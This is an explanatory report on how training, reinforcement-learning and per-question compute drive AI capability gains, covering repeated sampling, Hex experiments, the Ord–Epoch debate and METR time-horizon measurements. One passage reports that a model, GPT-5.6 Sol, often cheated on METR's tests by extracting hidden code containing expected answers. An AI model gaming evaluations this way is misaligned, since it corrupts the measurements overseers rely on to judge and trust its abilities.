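Growth in training compute explains perhaps a third to two thirds of recent gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Part of the rest comes from a steep rise since 2024 in the compute that a finished model uses on each question. Developers have also used more compute for reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning. On most tests, scores rise much less than proportionally with either kind of compute.

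### How a model works harder on a question

A language model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can only use more computation on a question by producing more tokens. A model with 35 billion weights needs about 7 × 10¹² operations to write a 100-token answer. If it first reasons for 10,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many operations.

Developers can spend more compute on a question in several ways. A model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps, which lets it detect mistakes and try another approach. It can answer the same question many times, and a program or a vote then picks one answer. It can also search, as chess programs do, by exploring several next steps and dropping the unpromising ones. Some products divide a question among several copies of a model. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's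 Claude Research, which does this, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent would and 15 times as many as a simple chat.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
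|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When success is rare, making ten times as many attempts raises the chance of at least one success almost tenfold, an elasticity close to 1. The elasticity can never exceed 1, because each extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed.

A real test mixes easy and hard questions. If the share of questions with a per-attempt chance of success below p is proportional to p^b for small p, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b). With b at 0.3, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by about half. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes power laws in repeated sampling to this variation in difficulty.

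The formula counts a success whenever any attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right one. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use software that checks formal proofs. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the user takes the first accepted answer, it is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With p and f both at 1%, the accepted answer is right half the time, whether the model tries a hundred times or a million. Cutting f to 0.1% raises this to 91%. Harder problems have a lower p, so they need stricter checkers, with a lower f, to keep the same accuracy.

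A majority vote can replace the checker if the right answer is the most common one. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time will almost always win such a vote after enough attempts. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose that wrong answer. Attempts by one model are also not fully independent. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, its chance of success on each attempt may be effectively zero, and more attempts won't help.

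### Training and playing compute in Hex

Board games allow cleaner measurements, because an experimenter can vary training compute and playing compute separately. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained the networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting games.

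Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. He ran 1,024 games between each pair of snapshots to calculate Elo ratings. He set the top of the scale with a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. All the training took about 500 hours on gaming GPUs.

On every board, the best rating for a given training budget was flat at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Along the straight line, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, twice as much as in the historical chess record. With the same conversion from Elo to odds as for chess, which *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also uses, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as training compute to the power of 1.25.

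That result is slightly super-linear. In Jones's summary, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, which means odds of two to one and an elasticity of 1. He notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had compute and the highest number won. The 500-point slope may somewhat overstate the gain from training, because Jones always let the search examine 64 positions per move, and a larger network uses more compute on each.

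Harder games need more compute before performance improves. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took over 100,000 times as much compute as on the 3 × 3 board.

Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board between 1 and 512 positions. For a constant rating, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the playing compute. If T is training compute and t the compute per game, t is therefore proportional to T^(−1.18). The cheapest way to play n games at a given strength minimises T + nt, which gives

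T = 1.18nt

The developer should therefore spend slightly more compute on training than on all the games together. If the number of games rises tenfold, the developer should use 2.9 times as much compute for training and about 70% less per game. The same logic applies to a popular language model, although there is no reason to expect the exponent from Hex to carry over. The trade-off between training and search also has limits, because a search must examine at least one position, and each network's rating levelled off as its search grew.

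### The o1 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against the compute o1 used while answering. Both showed nearly straight lines with compute on a logarithmic axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such an axis can easily mislead, because each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of compute.

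OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord worked out from the spacing that each axis covered a factor of about 100. He also used a later OpenAI chart that added the next model, o3. The table converts his readings into odds of a right answer.

| Compute varied | Increase | Accuracy | Odds | Elasticity of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While answering, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 0.25 to 4 | 0.6 |
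| In training, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.3 |
| In training, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 0.35 to 7.3 | 0.33 |

Training compute here almost certainly means the compute used for reinforcement learning only. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that if it included pre-training, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pre-training.

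### How reinforcement learning works, and where it levels off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the first large public study of how reinforcement learning scales. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems.
2. A program gives each attempt a score according to its final answer.
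3. The training software subtracts the average score for that problem. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with positive scores and less likely to write the others.

The software doesn't need examples of good reasoning. Habits such as checking a result become more common because attempts that include them are more likely to end in a right answer. But the model has to succeed sometimes, because if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1%, all 16 fail 85% of the time.

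Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 problems and measured its success rate R on 1,000 others. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, a run has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid, half at C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. A power law in the success rate fitted less well, which makes sense for a quantity that can't exceed 100%.

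The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the study's largest run, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The study also showed that methods differ in the best performance they can reach as well as in how fast they improve, and that some methods that look better in short runs do worse in long ones.

Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The machines that generate the attempts and those that adjust the weights use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The added precision, used on both kinds of machine, reduced this mismatch. A ceiling can therefore come from an avoidable numerical problem rather than a limit on what the model could learn.

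The ceilings also apply to one model and one set of problems, which the researchers reused as the run got longer. A larger model with 16 expert sub-networks outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. A developer that keeps adding problems and enlarging the model may therefore move from one S-curve to the next. The study doesn't show how much compute each move would take.

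### Ord's case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning has helped mostly by making longer reasoning useful, and that its own returns are poor. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he took to be its base. He drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and measured how far below the line the base model fell. This gap is the gain at equal output length, and he credited the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

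| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest outputs had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. The comparison covers one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed the pairing. Splitting the improvement between reinforcement learning and longer outputs is useful for estimating costs, but it doesn't measure how much each would help alone, because the base model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the reinforcement learning.

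Ord derived a rule from the o1 charts that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves performance by the same amount as 100 times as much compute per question. He thinks this is because reinforcement learning provides so little information. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

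The early gains were nevertheless cheap, because reinforcement learning started from a small base. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, and saved the developer from using three times as many tokens on every question. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, which xAI suggested was true of Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more such jump before the cheap gains ran out.

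Ord also estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumes, citing Jones and Epoch AI, that 100 times the pre-training compute is worth 1,000 times the compute per question. But Jones's rate gives 15², or 225 times, and with that number Ord's method yields about 50,000. That is still impractical, but the difference shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the estimate.

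### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, longer reasoning is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning makes possible some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of compute. Ord's exchange rate can't be used to value those tasks.

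Epoch AI has two main objections to Ord's argument. First, the price of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a method that costs 100 times too much today could become affordable in two to three years. Second, Ord had little data and read slopes off a few points on charts without numbers. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI's methods have improved as much, matching the gain from 100 times the compute per question would take about 100 times the reinforcement learning, instead of Ord's 10,000 times. Epoch AI concedes that those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3.

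Falling prices don't fully answer Ord. They help a user who waits for a given ability to get cheaper, but a user who always wants the best model may keep paying for long reasoning on ever harder tasks. Epoch AI has the better case on reinforcement learning, because an exchange rate from one company's early models is a poor basis for ruling out further progress. The best reasoning models have also kept gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no sign yet of the slowdown one would expect if an important source of progress had run out. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gains.

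### Larger models and longer runs

Two papers from September 2026 measure returns under more controlled conditions. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The models had to add lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an even number of ones, and find an item in a list. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items long, with 100 problems at each length.

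Success fell roughly exponentially with length. For addition, the fitted curve was proportional to e^(−n/ν), plus a small constant, where ν measures how long a list the model can handle. ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, growing as the 0.69th power of the number of weights (95% interval 0.53–0.85). A model twice as large can therefore handle lists about 1.6 times as long. The exponents for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1.

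Larger models didn't clearly use fewer tokens to solve problems, so the compute for a correct answer of a given length rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The elasticity with respect to compute per question is therefore also about 0.7. If a developer increases training text in step with model size, training compute grows as the square of the number of weights, and the elasticity with respect to training compute is half that, about 0.35. These models learned by imitation and come from two different base families, so the result may not hold for models that developers train directly at each size. Another limitation is that a short computer program can solve these tasks perfectly.

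Zheng and colleagues studied agents that work for hours on research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code or proving theorems, and keep their best solution so far. They tested ten models on 71 tasks from two benchmarks, with four or five models attempting each type of task. They converted the average score to odds and modelled those odds as a power of running time, with an exponent that depends on the model and the type of task. Curves fitted to the early part of the runs predicted later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points out of 100. This was better than the 3.1-point error from assuming no further progress, but much of the curves' accuracy came from how little the scores changed.

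The researchers compared scores after 4 and 12 hours on one benchmark, and after 40% and 100% of the allowed time on the other. The average score across both rose from 38.3 to 44.9. When the scores are converted to odds, each 1% of extra time raised the odds by only about 0.25 to 0.3%. On an average task, 83% of the models made progress in the first interval measured and 48% in the last. The researchers therefore designed a rule that stops a run when the expected gain no longer justifies continuing. In a replay of old runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by 2 to 3%.

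Returns may be much better at very small budgets. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that the length of task an AI can complete first rises in proportion to spending, as it does for people paid by the hour, and then levels off. In February 2026 Ord commented on the post that the measured curves start even more steeply. He judged by eye that for some models the length grows as at least the fifth power of compute, so doubling the budget would allow tasks at least 32 times as long. This may be mostly a start-up effect, because an agent that runs out of budget while still reading the instructions completes nothing.

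### Why GPT-5 could need less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to outside estimates, but OpenAI has published neither figure and the estimate for GPT-5 is rough.

If capability depended on training compute alone, GPT-5 would be weaker than GPT-4.5. The comparison is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which describes prediction error for models trained in one particular way, and GPT-4.5 may well be better at predicting text. Total training compute includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and an extra operation can improve capability far more in one than in the other.

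Suppose the odds of a right answer are proportional to P^0.6 × R^0.3, where P is pre-training compute and R is reinforcement-learning compute. The 0.3 comes from the o1 chart, and the 0.6 is only for illustration.

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1.0 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 60 | 1.3 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.4 |
| D | 400 | 200 | 600 | 11 |

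Model B beats model A with 40% less compute, so anyone who fitted a curve to total compute would find that more compute lowers performance. Model C has the best split for its budget, with a third of its compute spent on reinforcement learning. The developer can make the gain from A to C only once. After that, the developer has to increase both inputs together, and ten times the total compute multiplies the odds by eight.

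Accuracy also depends on the compute used per question. On OpenAI's chart, o1's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% with no change in its training. A scaling law for reasoning models therefore needs separate terms for pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute per question, and a test score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how long the model was allowed to reason. Capability can also keep rising for a while after training runs stop growing, as long as developers can still divide compute better among the three or afford longer reasoning.

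## Long tasks and compounding reliability

Reasoning models can work on one problem for hours, and much of the work that people pay for takes at least that long. A long task has many steps, so a slightly lower error rate per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. This is the strongest technical argument that short tests understate the returns to more compute.

### The step formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, treat a long task like the ten-token test answers discussed earlier. Each step succeeds with the same probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, so an AI system finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length it finishes half the time:

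H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

A test of single steps would show almost no progress between the last two rows, yet the system in the last row finishes tasks ten times as long. By the same formula, task length can grow exponentially while accuracy gains shrink. If H starts at one step and doubles each year, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%.

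### How real models depart from the formula

The researchers tested the formula on seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

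All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, their success rate would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, but even the best model's fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size. Each model family had at most four sizes, though, so the researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law.

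Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With every earlier answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy further, and more mistakes lowered it more. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. In their explanation, a model trained to produce likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Models with over 200 billion weights largely overcame the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning.

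Self-conditioning can't explain the short runs in this experiment, because a run counts as failed at its first mistake. It matters more in ordinary work, where mistakes can be fixed. If a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the model has a 50% chance of finishing about 693 steps instead of 69. A model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes loses much of that benefit.

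Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could add up no more than six numbers with 80% reliability. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, these lengths imply accuracies of 99.95% and 99.99% per step, and it would take more than ten thousand single-step questions to tell the two models apart. This supports the claim that short tests hide progress, but the comparison leaves out how much compute the models used. The researchers also acknowledge that success at adding numbers is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

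### The step the argument leaves out

To get from accuracy to returns on hardware, one needs to know how the error rate depends on compute.

1. Suppose the error per step, ε = 1 − p, falls as KC^(−κ), where C is compute.
2. When ε is small, ln p is almost exactly −ε, so H ≈ 0.69/ε.
3. Therefore H ≈ (0.69/K) × C^κ.

The elasticity of task length with respect to compute is κ. Halving the error doubles the length, but compounding doesn't reduce the compute needed to halve the error. Length grows faster than compute only if κ exceeds 1, meaning that doubling the compute cuts the error by more than half.

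The measured exponents are much lower. In the re-fitted Chinchilla law, prediction error above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.178. If errors per step fell at that rate, ten times the compute would allow tasks 1.5 times as long, and doubling their length would take 49 times the compute. Laber and colleagues measured length directly in experiments with long lists, and their results imply that its elasticity with respect to training compute is about 0.35.

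Sinha and colleagues are still right that a flattening score can be misleading. Unlike a score, the length of task a model can complete has no ceiling, so it can keep growing exponentially as compute does, even at an elasticity of 0.178. Their argument shows that progress needn't fade, but it doesn't show that returns are super-linear.

The formula in step 3 also ignores error correction. If a model catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the task length it can handle becomes 0.69/(ε(1 − r)), so raising r from 90% to 99% makes that length ten times as long with no change in ε. If more compute both lowered ε and raised r, the two effects would multiply. This is the most plausible way for the elasticity to exceed 1, but none of these experiments measures how r depends on compute.

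### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the best-known measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

1. The researchers collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.
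2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves.
3. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each system they fitted the curve

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time and β measures how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty. AI agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

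The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, doubling every 207 days on average (95% interval 166–240). Horizons at 80% reliability doubled at about the same pace but were four to six times shorter.

These data can be used to test the step formula. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The observed gap is larger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more direct reason to doubt the formula. On tasks of roughly two hours, near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk were constant, almost all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Many failures therefore seem to come from particular things a model can't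 do, which reducing random mistakes wouldn't fix.

Models also appear to have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, while o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early.

### The limits of the measure

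The best models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of those. According to the organisation's progress report, the suite was "nearly saturated" by February, and METR (2026) was already planning longer tasks. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

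Near that limit, a few tasks and minor statistical choices can change the result a lot. In March METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of long public ones. Surprisingly, counting its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a curve fitted without those failures could fall more steeply. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the best models' horizons too. Correcting them might cut those horizons by 30%, though the analysis is consistent with anything from 0 to 60%.

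Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

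The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because many errors affect old and new models alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. More skilled people may also have done the harder tasks, which could distort the trend as well, but this has not been tested.

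Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for these systems, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

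### The elasticity with algorithms fixed

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how the horizon depends on training compute alone. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family share nearly the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than usual.

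A single power law fitted both families fairly well, with an elasticity of about 0.45. This estimate adjusts for the poor balance between size and training text in some models.

| Change in training compute | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 4.6 times | 2 times as long |
| 10 times | 2.8 times as long |
| 160 times | 10 times as long |

Doubling compute would lengthen a one-hour horizon to about 82 minutes. Getting from one hour to a working month of 167 hours would take nearly 80,000 times the compute if algorithms never improved.

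The elasticity might fall at larger scales, since the lines levelled off near the top and a curve with a declining elasticity fitted slightly better. The evidence also comes from only two model families, neither made up of reasoning models, so 0.45 may not apply to systems trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. It is still the most direct estimate available, and it would have to more than double to reach 1.

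### What a compute slowdown would do

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues also have to account for better algorithms. They treat an algorithmic improvement as equivalent to extra training compute, so

growth of horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

They then assume that compute for experiments is what limits research on algorithms. If so, both terms in the brackets depend on compute, and halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon. Allowing for the number of human researchers changes that reduction only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

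The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if compute kept to its past trend. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than they would on the past trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the elasticity also declines with scale, week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

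The forecast's dates already look too late. At one doubling every 207 days, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, but METR measured roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. Its more useful result is the size of the delay, which could be several years even if the starting point is wrong.

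### Horizons have outpaced training compute

Since 2018 the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, or 2.06 doublings. The raw ratio in the table is the horizon's yearly doublings divided by 2.06. The last column shows the part of the horizon's growth that training compute would explain at an elasticity of 0.45.

| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year | Raw ratio | Share due to training compute |
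|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 0.9 | 53% |
| From 2023 | METR | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.4 | 34% |
| From 2024 | METR | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.0 | 23% |

The last two periods end with models released in late 2025. Newsroom America's later summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months, which implies a raw ratio of 1.5.

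A raw ratio above 1 looks like super-linear returns to training compute, but it also includes the effects of everything else that improved. For example, GPT-5's horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's, while Epoch AI estimates that it used only about three times the training compute. Attributing the whole gain to compute would give an elasticity of 3.6, eight times the figure for the model families.

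Better algorithms are one obvious explanation, but they would have had to improve very fast. By the equation above, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 3.5-fold a year to explain the 2019–2025 trend. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the same rate, with a margin of error from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The trend from 2023 requires about 17-fold a year, which is within that range, but the trend from 2024 requires about 125-fold, which is far above it.

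Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. Its early gains required little additional training compute, and it taught models to use tools and persist through long tasks. Kwa and colleagues consider it a possible cause of the faster growth since 2024 but warn that it could be a one-time boost. Training compute figures also leave out the extra compute that models now use while working.

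The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time from 2024 onward fell from 109 days to 89, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. Fithian's results suggest another distortion, in that growth looked faster during 2023 and 2024 because horizons were passing through the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But this can't explain all of the fast growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, had horizons of 60 and 320 minutes. Both are beyond the easy stretch, and they imply a doubling time of under four months.

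Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can score, and METR's original suite consists of such tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America, the measurements included longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

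### Could the trend be faster than exponential?

Kwa and colleagues argue that the 50% horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if anyone builds an AI system that can complete every task human experts can, however long, with at least 50% reliability. Such a system's 50% horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In the step formula, any constant rate of lasting errors, however low, gives a finite horizon. For the horizon to be infinite, a system must repair its mistakes well enough that they stop accumulating as tasks get longer. Close to that point, a small improvement in repair could take the horizon from a year to infinity while hardly changing what the system can do in a day. The argument also doesn't establish when this would happen or how much compute the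 system would need.

A second argument is that AI systems are starting to speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours, roughly where the best models now are. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

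Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it. The acceleration is also clear only when unreleased models are included. Zvi thinks it is real, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump and no lasting change of pace.

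For models released from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted poorly. But with only 12 frontier models, the data could hardly distinguish exponential growth from growth slightly faster than exponential. The faster growth since then could be the start of a gradual acceleration, or a switch from one exponential to a steeper one when the use of reinforcement learning grew rapidly. The original suite's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations because the newest models are at its limit.

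Evidence from workplaces points to slower growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they cover the kind of work the benchmark is meant to represent.

METR's earlier check for this problem was more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16, adding points for features such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the less messy ones. But none of the tasks scored above 8, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

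## How compute buys better algorithms

Training compute accounts for only about a quarter to a half of the growth in METR's time horizons, and researchers usually credit much of the rest to better algorithms. But developers find and test new algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, so some of the progress that looks independent of hardware depends on it indirectly.

### Effective compute and how fast it grows

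If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency, A, has doubled. A developer with training compute C can then match one with twice the compute and the old method, so forecasters call A × C effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

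Researchers estimate A in three ways. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it at successive dates, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. They can fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date. Or they can retrain a model with one improvement removed and see how much more compute it needs.

In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the main estimates. He led two of the studies, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest central estimate comes from Aaron Scher.

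| Source | Method | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of prediction error | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in time horizons, minus the effect of compute | 3.5-fold | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2–50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2–400 |
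| Scher | Compute needed for a fixed score | 20-fold | 2–200 |

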